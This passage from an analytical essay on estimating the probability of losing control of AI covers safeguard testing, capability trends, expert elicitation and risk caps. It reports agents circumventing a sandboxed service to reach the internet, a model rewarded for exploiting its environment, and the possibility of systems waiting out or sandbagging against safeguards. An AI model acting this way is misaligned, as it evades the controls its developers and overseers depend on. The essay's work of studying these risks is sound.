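Reporting also depends on how it affects the company. METR acknowledges that while drafting its report and negotiating redactions, it considered that the report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, though it stands by its conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Companies know how many tasks their systems perform, so if these logs also recorded tasks without failures, they could provide the total needed to calculate a failure rate. Until then, reported incidents are useful mainly for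 showing that a kind of failure is possible and how it happened.

### Safeguards against a system that adapts

The rule of 3/n assumes that the failure rate stays the same from one trial to the next. That is often reasonable for a pump, but an AI agent can learn from a failed attempt and change its approach, as happened after OpenAI repaired the shared service. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. About 35 hours later, agents had found another way, so a test covering only the first day would have recorded no safeguard failures.

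Training can produce the same effect over a longer period. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the main model behind the breach for completing tasks by exploiting its environment, and that such probing became more common over part of one training run. Each success against a weak barrier made further attempts more likely. The model had also trained during weeks when agents could use the shared service to exchange messages and reach the internet, so some of its training took place while safeguards were already failing.

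A long record without failures can also come from a system that never tried to get around the safeguard. If a capable system recognized that an attempt would probably fail, it might wait until conditions changed. A million tasks without an attempt would provide no information about how well the safeguard works against one.

Testers allow for this by assuming a worst-case model. They set the propensity to one, so that every trial includes a determined attempt. The attacker, played by a team of people or another AI model, knows how the safeguard works, gets many attempts and keeps whatever succeeds. AISI similarly concluded from its incident that evaluations should assume a capable model may try to exceed its remit, and that containment shouldn't depend on the model choosing not to test its limits. OpenAI says it is developing tools that use its own models to attack its research environments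 regularly.

A safeguard's average failure rate can understate the risk from an AI system that learns which strategies work. Suppose testers try ten strategies equally often, and nine never get past the safeguard while one does so 40% of the time. The average failure rate is 4%, but a system that learns to use the successful strategy would get past the safeguard 40% of the time. A modeller who expects the system to adapt should use the higher figure.

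The worst-case rate is an upper bound on the risk only if the attackers in the test are at least as good at defeating the safeguard as the system it has to contain. Weaker attackers may miss a strategy that a more capable model would find, however many attacks they try. The bound can also be far above the actual risk if the system rarely tries to defeat its safeguards, but if it is lowered using a measured propensity, the doubts about propensity tests apply to the new estimate too.

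Worst-case results also go out of date. OpenAI warns that research and production environments change quickly, and that several unrelated changes can together create a gap in safeguards. Earlier clean trials count for less once a developer introduces a new model, adds a tool or repairs a service. A developer that replaced its model every month would need about three million clean adversarial trials each month to keep a bound of one in a million without relying on older results.

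## Estimating the inputs for systems not yet built

Most risk models cover years in which developers will release many new AI systems, which nobody can test yet. Modellers can estimate the inputs for those years by extending trends from existing systems or by asking experts for their judgement. Capability has a trend they can extend, but safeguards don't, so they have to rely mostly on expert judgement to estimate the safeguard inputs.

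### Extending a capability trend

The best-known trend is METR's time horizon. In January METR (2026) released new estimates, with a doubling time of 89 days in the data since 2024 and about 196 days in the full series since 2019. If the horizon doubles every *d* days, it grows over *t* days by a factor of

2^(t/d)

Over two years, the faster rate gives about 290-fold growth and the slower one about 13-fold. Both rates describe the same series of models. The modeller has to decide whether the years before 2024 are still relevant, and that choice changes the projected growth by a factor of 22.

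METR's November update doesn't settle how capable future systems will be. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. At the original trend's four-month doubling time, they would grow 64-fold in two years. But Kinniment and colleagues warn in their title that the relevant capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

The growth rate of time horizons is still better known than their level. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exact, although some of these times come from a few attempts or a rough guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for the uncertainty in these times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times have a systematic error as large as the differences between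 people. The measured growth rate would also be too low if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, because it would have recorded those tasks as shorter than they are for a typical expert.

Over two years, a 10% error can turn 290-fold growth into anything from 180-fold to 550-fold. Uncertainty about the starting point widens the range further. METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours. Thirteen-fold growth from the lowest figure gives about 150 hours, which is less than a month of full-time work. Growth of 290-fold from the highest gives nearly 80,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work. Other choices matter much less. For example, METR (2026) found in a March note that capping tasks at eight hours lowers the 50% horizon by only 10% to 15%.

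Equal increases on METR's chart may also represent unequal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then rises almost linearly. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If models passed through the easier range during the years used to fit a trend, the fitted rate is too high for later years.

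The opposite error is also possible, because AI now speeds up AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also cautions that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Doubling the speed of progress squares the growth factor over a given period, so 13-fold growth in two years becomes about 175-fold.

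### From a time horizon to a dangerous capability

Even a modeller who knew the exact horizon for 2028 would still need to estimate, as an input to the risk models, whether a system with that horizon could deceive its monitors, break out of a sandbox or plan over months. The horizon is an average over software tasks and doesn't measure these abilities. Earlier in 2026, METR found that agents could finish projects that take experts days but were still poor at stealth and strategy.

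Success on real work varies just as widely within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March and 46% in October. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. According to Naam, the gap between such results and extrapolations of METR's chart is widening. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

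Training methods give a reason to expect some dangerous abilities before others. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success, works best where a computer can check the result. A computer can easily check whether a model has broken into a server, but not whether a plan will still look innocent to an investigator in three months. Hacking should therefore arrive earlier than the general trend suggests, and long-term concealment later. This is a guess about training methods, and it would be wrong if a developer found a good way to reward concealment, even by accident.

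The 50% success level is also arbitrary for this purpose. Suppose a model with a 20-hour horizon completes 80% of 4-hour tasks. If its success rate falls symmetrically on a logarithmic scale of task length, it completes 20% of 100-hour tasks. Ten independent attempts at such a task would have an 89% chance of at least one success. An attack that a system can retry unnoticed therefore becomes feasible well before the system's horizon reaches the attack's length. If being noticed once would end the attack permanently, the system may need a much longer horizon.

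### Safeguards without a trend

Nobody publishes a comparable series for safeguards. METR can compare models from different years because it gives them the same tasks, but a safeguard's failure rate depends on who attacks it, and attackers improve. A useful series would need each year's attackers to test both old and new safeguards, so that analysts could distinguish improvements in safeguards from improvements in attacks. Developers would have to keep old safeguards working and publish all the results, including unfavorable ones.

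The nearest substitute is a measure of effort. OpenAI reports that its documented work on safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, grew by 77% between January and September 2026. No one has shown how many workweeks it takes to halve a failure rate. The growth also sped up after the Hugging Face incident, so it reflects a management decision made after an accident, which makes it a poor basis for fitting a smooth curve.

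Because of such links, a modeller shouldn't draw future capability and future safeguards independently. A simple example has two possible speeds of progress and two levels of protection, all equally likely, with these probabilities of losing control:

| | Weak safeguards | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 2% | 0.2% |
| Fast progress | 20% | 2% |

If speed and protection are independent, the average risk is about 6%. If fast progress always leaves safeguards weak, because developers have no time to test them, the risk is about 10%. If fast progress always brings strong safeguards, because alarmed companies invest more in them and AI does much of the work, the risk is 2%. A copula could represent either kind of dependence, but the modeller would still have to decide which to assume. A few scenarios for the speed of progress, with safeguards estimated separately within each,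 are more informative.

### SaferAI's method for cyberattacks

Where trends run out, risk analysts turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. The research organisation SaferAI has developed a detailed version for AI-enabled cyberattacks, in which people use AI to do harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

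1. Choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gave 560 possibilities, which the team reduced to nine, such as a criminal group extorting a small company with ransomware.
2. Break each scenario into risk factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate a baseline for attackers without useful AI, from historical data and case studies.
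4. Choose measurable indicators of AI capability. The team used two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, each with 40 tasks.
5. Ask experts what each risk factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers in a Bayesian network and run a Monte Carlo simulation.

The calculation in the last step is

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

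where P(success) is itself a product of the stages, each conditional on the one before. With 20 groups, 50 attempts each, three stages with success rates of 30%, 50% and 40%, and damage of $100,000, the expected damage is $6 million a year. If AI raises all six numbers by a fifth, it becomes about $18 million. Moderate help at every point triples the harm.

The fifth step uses a protocol called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first work alone, and for every factor and every level of AI capability they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. They then discuss their reasons in a workshop led by superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and afterwards estimate everything again alone. The discussion helps experts notice questions they misread,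 and the private second round lets them change their minds without having to follow the most confident speaker.

The simulation draws all the factors in a round from a single expert. People who expect AI to help attackers greatly at one stage tend to expect it at others, and drawing each factor independently would lose that correlation. Suppose one expert thinks AI raises each of the six numbers by 20% and another thinks 50%. Keeping each expert's answers together multiplies the product of the six numbers by 7.2 on average, while mixing their answers factor by factor multiplies it by only 6.1.

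SaferAI tested its use of experts in one small experiment by giving a reviewer twelve baseline probabilities to check. Three were false and supported by false reasons, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging for quantities that a specialist knows from experience, but it doesn't show that he could recognize a false estimate about an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

### What the experts and the language models estimated

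Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, carried out the full procedure for one of the nine scenarios, the ransomware attack on a small company. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert had up to 50 estimates to make per round, one for each of ten factors at each of five capability levels. SaferAI estimates that this scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

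The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities grew with the capability of the imagined AI. Some of that difference is unavoidable because a probability cannot exceed 100%. More worryingly, experts whose estimates were far from the group's average did not reliably give wider ranges, as they ought to have. The correlation between an estimate's distance from the average and the width of its range ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave the same answers for every capability level, and another estimated that one factor would be a third as large with AI as in the baseline without it.

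For the other scenarios, the team replaced the human experts with a large language model (LLM), Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented specialists. Both the experts and the LLM answered for the ransomware scenario. There, the LLM's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and always within 15%, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded in the risk model, so the increase in total risk based on the experts' estimates could be more than ten times the increase based on the LLM's.

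The LLM also gave narrower ranges, and it sometimes estimated less risk from a more capable AI. In two of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of late 2025 even reduces the modelled damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the LLM's assumption that clumsy tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to an artefact: the LLM replaced lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which cut off the high values and lowered the mean. They advise against using any of the exact numbers for decisions.

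Agreement between people and an LLM would not prove either right, because the LLM learned from what people have written. An LLM estimating the probability of losing control of AI would also be assessing systems like itself. If it shared their flaws, those flaws could cause it to underestimate the danger.

Murray and colleagues intended the method to cover loss of control, but they note that the baseline works differently there because the risk does not exist without AI. Most of the questions put to experts depend on that baseline. A specialist can say that AI would double the number of ransomware attempts because there is an existing number to start from. For an AI system that escapes its developer, the historical rate is close to zero, so the specialist has to estimate the whole rate. SaferAI has since said it is taking a very different, more qualitative approach to loss of control.

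### Narrow questions or the bottom line

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, thinks the decomposition is a mistake even for cyberattacks. In a public exchange with SaferAI, he argued that experts would do better if someone described the new AI system to them in detail and asked directly how much damage to expect. They would then consider whatever they thought important. SaferAI's formula leaves out several things that could greatly change the total: many more attackers adopt an attack that turns out to be profitable, easy targets run out, defenders invest after heavy losses, and governments may step in.

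SaferAI replied that the experts in its workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about and agree on. It cited older research in which detailed elicitation gave better results than asking for a total. Unlike a single figure, a detailed model also shows which stage of an attack contributes most to the risk. Experts who answer one broad question may each have a different scenario in mind, so some of their disagreement may be misunderstanding.

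Roger did not see easier agreement as an advantage. If experts agree on all the parts but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together. A model that uses only their answers about the parts then replaces that disagreement with the organiser's own choice of structure.

SaferAI's own paper supports him on this point. Murray and colleagues concede that splitting a question forces the modeller to list specific routes and to miss some that an expert would have allowed for implicitly. They add that experts can imagine different mechanisms behind a narrow question too, in which case their combined answers may not describe a coherent scenario. In the exchange, SaferAI also admitted that it doesn't know whether the gain from narrow questions remains after the answers are multiplied together. It would like to run both methods and use one to check the other, but has lacked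 the time and money.

The missing routes have a standard place in a Bayesian network, called a leak term: the probability that the event happens in some way the model doesn't include. SaferAI sets it to zero for simplicity. If the modelled routes to a disaster total 2% and the leak is 5%, the overall probability is

1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.05) = 6.9%

and most of it comes from the part nobody has modelled. The leak can only come from a direct judgement, so a complete decomposition contains a small version of Roger's question.

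His objection is stronger for loss of control than for ransomware, because the routes are less familiar, the system may adapt to whatever blocks it, and companies and governments would react to early incidents. But his remedy is weaker there. A cybersecurity specialist's overall impression has some value because the specialist sees attacks every year and can learn from wrong guesses. Nobody has had that experience with permanent loss of control. SaferAI's worry about people answering different questions is also more serious, because definitions of loss of control differ widely.

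A modeller can ask the same experts both the narrow questions and the direct one. If an expert's narrow answers multiply to 2% but their direct answer is 10%, either the model lacks a route to loss of control that the expert believes in, or the expert's beliefs are inconsistent. A conversation with the expert can usually establish which. SaferAI's strongest argument is that detail shows where the risk comes from, and this holds even if the product of the narrow answers is wrong. The argument supports using the decomposition to find disagreements and the direct answer to check the total.

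Both methods are vulnerable to weak elicitation and sandbagging. Murray and colleagues point out that either would make every capability measurement too low at once, and that the probability of this could matter more than any other input.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known decomposed estimate for something close to loss of control is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. In a 2021 report, he asked how likely it is that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results. He considered systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans and understand their situation strategically, and gave each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones hold:

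| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful, unintended ways | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% |
| The outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

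The product is about 5%. By 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to above 10%.

Small changes are enough for that. Adding 10 percentage points to each of the first five steps raises the product to 12%, and subtracting 10 lowers it to 1.8%. Few people could confidently say whether their estimate for any single step is 40% or 50%. News about capabilities also has a limited effect on the product. A modeller who now considers the first step certain gets only 8%, unless the same news changes their estimates for the later steps.

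Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the 5% estimate was far too low and partly blamed its format. Critics use the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for cases where a forecaster splits an event into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, and gets a low total that depends more on the number of steps than on the evidence.

When an estimate that multiplies several steps comes out too low, the usual cause is that the forecaster didn't fully condition each step on the earlier ones. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and a catastrophe takes three steps, each with an independent 90% chance if alignment is hard and 10% if it is easy. Each step alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, alignment is probably hard. The second step then has an 82% chance, and the third has an 89% chance if the first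 two happen, so the correct product is 36.5%. Estimating these conditional probabilities takes effort, because the forecaster has to imagine a world in which the earlier steps have already happened.

Reluctance to give extreme probabilities also lowers the estimate. Many people will write 90% for a step they consider practically certain, and six steps at 90% multiply to 53%, while six at 98% multiply to 89%. A chain also counts only catastrophes that pass through every step, so other routes need their own estimates.

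Carlsmith knew of these dangers. He made every probability conditional and kept the number of steps small, but still arrived at a low figure. Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid arithmetic, so the fallacy gives us reason to examine the numbers but doesn't refute the result. People can also overestimate a probability, because a vivid, detailed story tends to feel more likely than its parts allow. Breaking the story into steps is a remedy for that.

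Soares later reversed the structure and argued that many things must go right for us to survive. If six things must go right and each has an 80% chance, the probability of survival is only 26%. The same objection applies to this version as to Carlsmith's, because success at one step makes success at the next more likely. If a forecaster builds both chains and the probabilities of catastrophe and survival don't add up to 100%, at least one of them is wrong. The format alone can shift an honest person's estimate a long way in either direction.

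### How far experts disagree

Direct estimates from experts do not agree any better. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Hubinger's figure is at least 26 times the superforecasters' median, though it covers a period about one eighth as long.

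Extinction is only one possible outcome of losing control, so none of these numbers can go directly into a model of loss of control. Some warnings about loss of control come without a probability. According to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project said after METR's report on Anthropic that he was very worried humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months.

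The wording of a question affects the answers even in large surveys. In a survey of AI researchers from late 2023, led by Katja Grace, the median probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. Another group of respondents estimated the probability that this happens because humans cannot control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is part of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. A modeller who uses "the expert median" as an input could therefore get a number twice as large from one wording as from the other.

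Averaging the estimates doesn't remove the problem. The arithmetic mean of 0.38% and 10% is about 5%, and the geometric mean, which gives equal weight to ratios, is about 2%. If people disagree because they imagine different events, neither mean estimates the probability of any one event. Keeping the estimates separate, as SaferAI does by sampling one expert at a time, at least preserves the disagreement in the result.

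### The record on AI progress

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. We have no track record for checking the calibration of loss-of-control forecasts, but we do have one for forecasts of AI capability. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts from its 2022 tournament with later results. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The median superforecaster had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

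The more worried group's better near-term forecasts are only weak evidence that it is right about the risk as well. A modeller who began with equal trust in both groups, and treated those averages as a single test, would now give the experts a weight of 72%, which would raise the combined estimate of the probability of extinction only from 1.7% to 2.3%. Even that increase may be too large, because predicting how fast benchmark scores will rise is a different skill from predicting whether safeguards will hold, and the institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on near-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

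Forecasters haven't yet learned to correct this bias. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its newer panel is still substantially underestimating progress. Specialists close to the subject have made the same error. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's central estimate was about 2 times, though its range begins at 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's. This account is second-hand, and thezvi had himself predicted faster progress.

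Forecasts of practical ability, by contrast, may have been too high. Naam says the original *AI 2027* scenario and extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimated performance on real research tasks. If that is right, the record supports raising capability inputs only for tests that a computer can mark. For what systems can do outside those tests, it supports a wider distribution in both directions.

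Sometimes a forecast can't be scored because the measurement it depends on fails. In an informal poll about the end of 2026, METR staff gave an average probability of 68% that the 50% time horizon would pass 16 hours and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. They also gave roughly a 40% chance that METR would have no comparable figure to report. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is either below 16 hours or far above 32, depending on how METR counts cheating, so the same model could appear to confirm either a low forecast or a high one.

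Checking calibration also takes many resolved questions. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of 20 independent events, about two should happen, and six or more would happen only about 1% of the time if the forecasts were well calibrated. Permanent loss of control can't provide 20 cases, but smaller events could, such as an agent running for a week without its developer's knowledge, or a monitor missing a sabotage attempt that a later audit finds. If experts gave probabilities for these events alongside their estimates for loss of control, a modeller could begin to weight the experts by their record on safeguards as well as on benchmarks.

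## What the resulting probability can be used for

Even with accurate inputs, a result is unreliable if the formula that combines them is wrong. The chance of this error is called model uncertainty, and a simulation does not account for it, no matter how many rounds it runs. How much it matters depends on the size of the result and how the result will be used.

### The chance that the model is wrong

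A study that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives that probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full probability as

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Gomez's weighted score gave a median of 1.65 × 10⁻⁸ per deployment for 2024 systems. Suppose there is a 1% chance that her model is wrong, and a 1% risk of losing control if it is. The total is then

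1.65 × 10⁻⁸ × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁴

or 1 in 10,000, about 6,000 times the model's own figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the simulation has contributed almost nothing. For the first term to be the larger one, the chance of an error would have to be below about 1 in 600,000. Even 1% is generous to a model whose result rises nearly 8,000-fold when its steepness is halved.

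Accounting for the chance that the model is wrong almost always raises a very low estimate, because practically any other value is higher. It can raise or lower the six-path preprint's estimate of 12.8%. With a 30% chance that the preprint's model is wrong, the total risk is about 9% if the risk in that case is 1%, and about 24% if it is 50%.

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew about heat from radioactive decay. A risk model would have the same kind of error if Leveson is right that accidents need not begin with a failed component. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Leaving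 common causes of failure out of a model of AI safeguards is a similar error.

The preprint's severity score is calculated incorrectly because it includes the chance of losing control, when it is supposed to take loss of control as given. Separate Python code reproduced the results of the Excel simulation, but a second program that uses the same formula repeats the same mistake.

Such errors are common enough that the chance of one can far exceed a tiny estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examine the collider estimate that Kent criticized, which was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. The argument for it needed about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per step would give it a 0.3% chance of containing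 a mistake.

An estimate is more reliable when a second, independent argument supports it. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. The existing models of loss of control can't support each other in this way because they estimate different events and partly rely on the same experts.

### Comparisons with other industries

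Modellers often explain a probability by comparing it with risks that society already accepts. Gomez compared her results with maximum probabilities for a reactor meltdown and an aircraft disaster. Her 2024 figure was lower than both, but her figure for raised capabilities was far higher. She likened the 2024 result to assessing an aeroplane that only travels on the ground. The preprint compares its 12.8% with one in a million, the level it says US and Canadian government departments usually treat as negligible. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* cites the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

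These figures have different units and concern different events:

| Probability | Event | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Damage to a reactor core (US benchmark) | One reactor for one year |
| 1 in 1 billion | Catastrophic failure of an aircraft (US limit) | One flight hour |
| 1 in 1 million | Harm from a contaminated site (negligible level) | Usually one exposed person over a lifetime |
| 1 in 60 million | Loss of control, Gomez's 2024 scenario | One deployment of one AI model |
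| 12.8% | Loss of control, six-path preprint | The whole world until 2070 |

Spread evenly over 44 years, the preprint's 12.8% comes to about 0.3% a year, roughly 30 times the reactor benchmark. Without that conversion, it looks 1,280 times as high. Converting Gomez's figure to a yearly risk raises it instead. If companies made a million independent deployments a year, each with a risk of 1 in 60 million, the chance of at least one loss of control would be about 1.6% a year, or 160 times the benchmark. The apparently reassuring comparison between Gomez's figure and the benchmark therefore depends on what counts as a deployment.

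Even a yearly probability of losing control of AI anywhere in the world isn't comparable with a limit for a single reactor. If 400 reactors all just met the benchmark, a core would be damaged about once every 25 years. Regulators can tolerate that because a damaged core need not harm the public if the containment holds, as it largely did at Three Mile Island in 1979. After a permanent loss of control of AI, no one would be able to set a stricter limit.

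Ord and colleagues account for severity by multiplying the probability by the number of deaths. If a society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths from an activity, the probability of that activity killing all 8 billion people could be no higher than 1 in 8 million. Applying the reactor benchmark of 1 in 10,000 to human extinction would mean accepting 800,000 expected deaths a year.

Engineers can also check their estimates for reactors and aircraft against accident records. Where the worst accident has never happened, Ord and colleagues recommend testing a model on the smaller, more common accidents it also predicts. Neither Gomez's model nor the preprint's predicts how often minor losses of control occur, so researchers can't test their figures even against the incidents of summer 2026.

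### What the 1975 reactor study achieved

SaferAI defends early, imprecise estimates by citing the 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). Before the study, the nuclear industry argued that physical barriers would stop any release of radiation, even in the worst accident. In 1966 experts recognized that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that a severe accident was possible but sufficiently improbable, and they needed probabilities to do so. AI developers face a similar change when they can no longer rely on their systems being too weak to cause harm.

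The study's figures drew intense criticism, and in 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected its findings. But the study had shown that most of the risk came from apparently minor events rather than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on. The Three Mile Island accident followed that pattern. The method also forced reactor operators to write down assumptions they had never stated, so critics could challenge a particular number instead of a general assurance. Regulators were eventually able to set numerical limits, such as the core-damage benchmark.

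The study's finding about minor events was a comparison between causes of accidents, so it could be right even if the estimate of overall risk was wrong by a large factor. Judging whether risk is below a limit requires an estimate of the overall level. The study therefore supports using early AI risk models to compare routes to loss of control more than it supports using them to decide whether the total risk is acceptable.

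The reactor analysts also had advantages that AI modellers lack. They had records of how often pumps and valves fail, and a design showing how the parts were connected. Touzet and colleagues explain that developers have no such blueprint for an AI system because its internal structure comes from an optimization process. A reactor also changes little in ten years, while developers may replace an AI model within months. Fabien Roger, who prefers direct estimates of the total risk, thinks modelling contributes much more to risk estimates for nuclear reactors than to those for cyberattacks or loss of control. SaferAI agreed with him about loss of control.

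The accident at Three Mile Island let regulators test the Reactor Safety Study within four years of its publication, and the harm was small enough for society to bear. AI incidents less severe than a loss of control may let modellers test their estimates in the same way, if they state in advance which incidents they expect and how often.

### What regulators and companies ask for

Public rules do not yet depend on a numerical probability of losing control. Touzet and colleagues note that the European Code of Practice calls on the developers who sign it to model systemic risks. They define risk modelling as building scenarios that lead from a source of danger to harm and estimating how likely and how severe each one is. They allow the estimate to be a qualitative category if the data don't support a number.

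OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices meet the Code and a Californian law on frontier AI. It covers models that the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might circumvent oversight. The internal models matter for loss of control because an AI system can undermine its developer's safeguards before any customer has access to it.

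Developers often state their conclusions in words rather than numbers. One reader could take a "low" risk to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million, and a company can change what it means by "low" without changing the word. Other labels describe capability rather than risk. OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking, for instance, describes what a model can do if nothing stops it. Touzet and colleagues stress that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its result.

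Companies can act on such labels without a probability. In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Three weeks later, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) set out the company's support for mandatory national rules based on capability. A regulator could enforce such rules by testing what a model can do, so errors in estimates of safeguard failure would not affect when the rules apply. But rules that ignored safeguards altogether would treat well-contained and poorly contained systems alike.

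Legislators also increasingly rely on the safety frameworks in which companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company can score highly by promising good risk management, even if control is likely to fail.

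Safety cases can combine numbers with other evidence. In the process described by *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the developer writes a safety case before a major decision, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) would require one before each new stage of development, including training as well as release. At each checkpoint, a team separate from the people managing the risks would also quantify the probability of catastrophe. If the safety case looked convincing but the team reported a high probability, the project would know that one of the two needed to be rechecked.

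Decision-makers can combine the probability with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely an accident seems. Regulators or operators do this in all five industries that Touzet and colleagues surveyed. An AI developer might, for example, require that no agent can alter the logs its monitors use. Touzet and colleagues warn that strong guarantees about the AI model itself are hard to give while its workings remain opaque, so they recommend research into systems whose safety developers can prove.

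### Capping each company's monthly risk

AI Futures Project proposes a legal limit on the estimated risk from an AI company's operations. The US government would appoint several outside risk assessors and give them the same access to AI companies that employees have. Each assessor would estimate the existential risk from a company's operations over a coming period. A weighted average of the estimates would have to stay below the limit, which might be 1% a month.

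Such a cap would reward anything that lowers the risk. A company could meet it by choosing an algorithm that is ten times less efficient but safer, or by withdrawing a model caught trying to influence its successor. A limit on computing power would not reward either choice. The paper rates a well-run cap as the best of its four options for slowing AI development, but also as one of the hardest to carry out.

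The cap of 1% a month comes from a worked example. The authors assume, "for the sake of example", that AI advancing at full speed would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at almost every intellectual task. They put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% at full speed and around 40% with the cap. Both percentages are judgements rather than model outputs. The authors acknowledge that the cap is enormously high by the standards of aviation. Converted to an hourly rate, it is about 14,000 times the limit for aircraft, and a takeover would be far worse than a crash.

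A monthly cap on risk also doesn't limit the total risk. If three companies each incur a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one takeover is about 42%, close to the 40% in the example. If the cap slows progress so much that the same advance takes 36 months, and the companies still incur a 1% risk each month, the chance rises to 66%. A regulator would need to lower the monthly cap as the period grew longer, or cap the total risk for the whole period.

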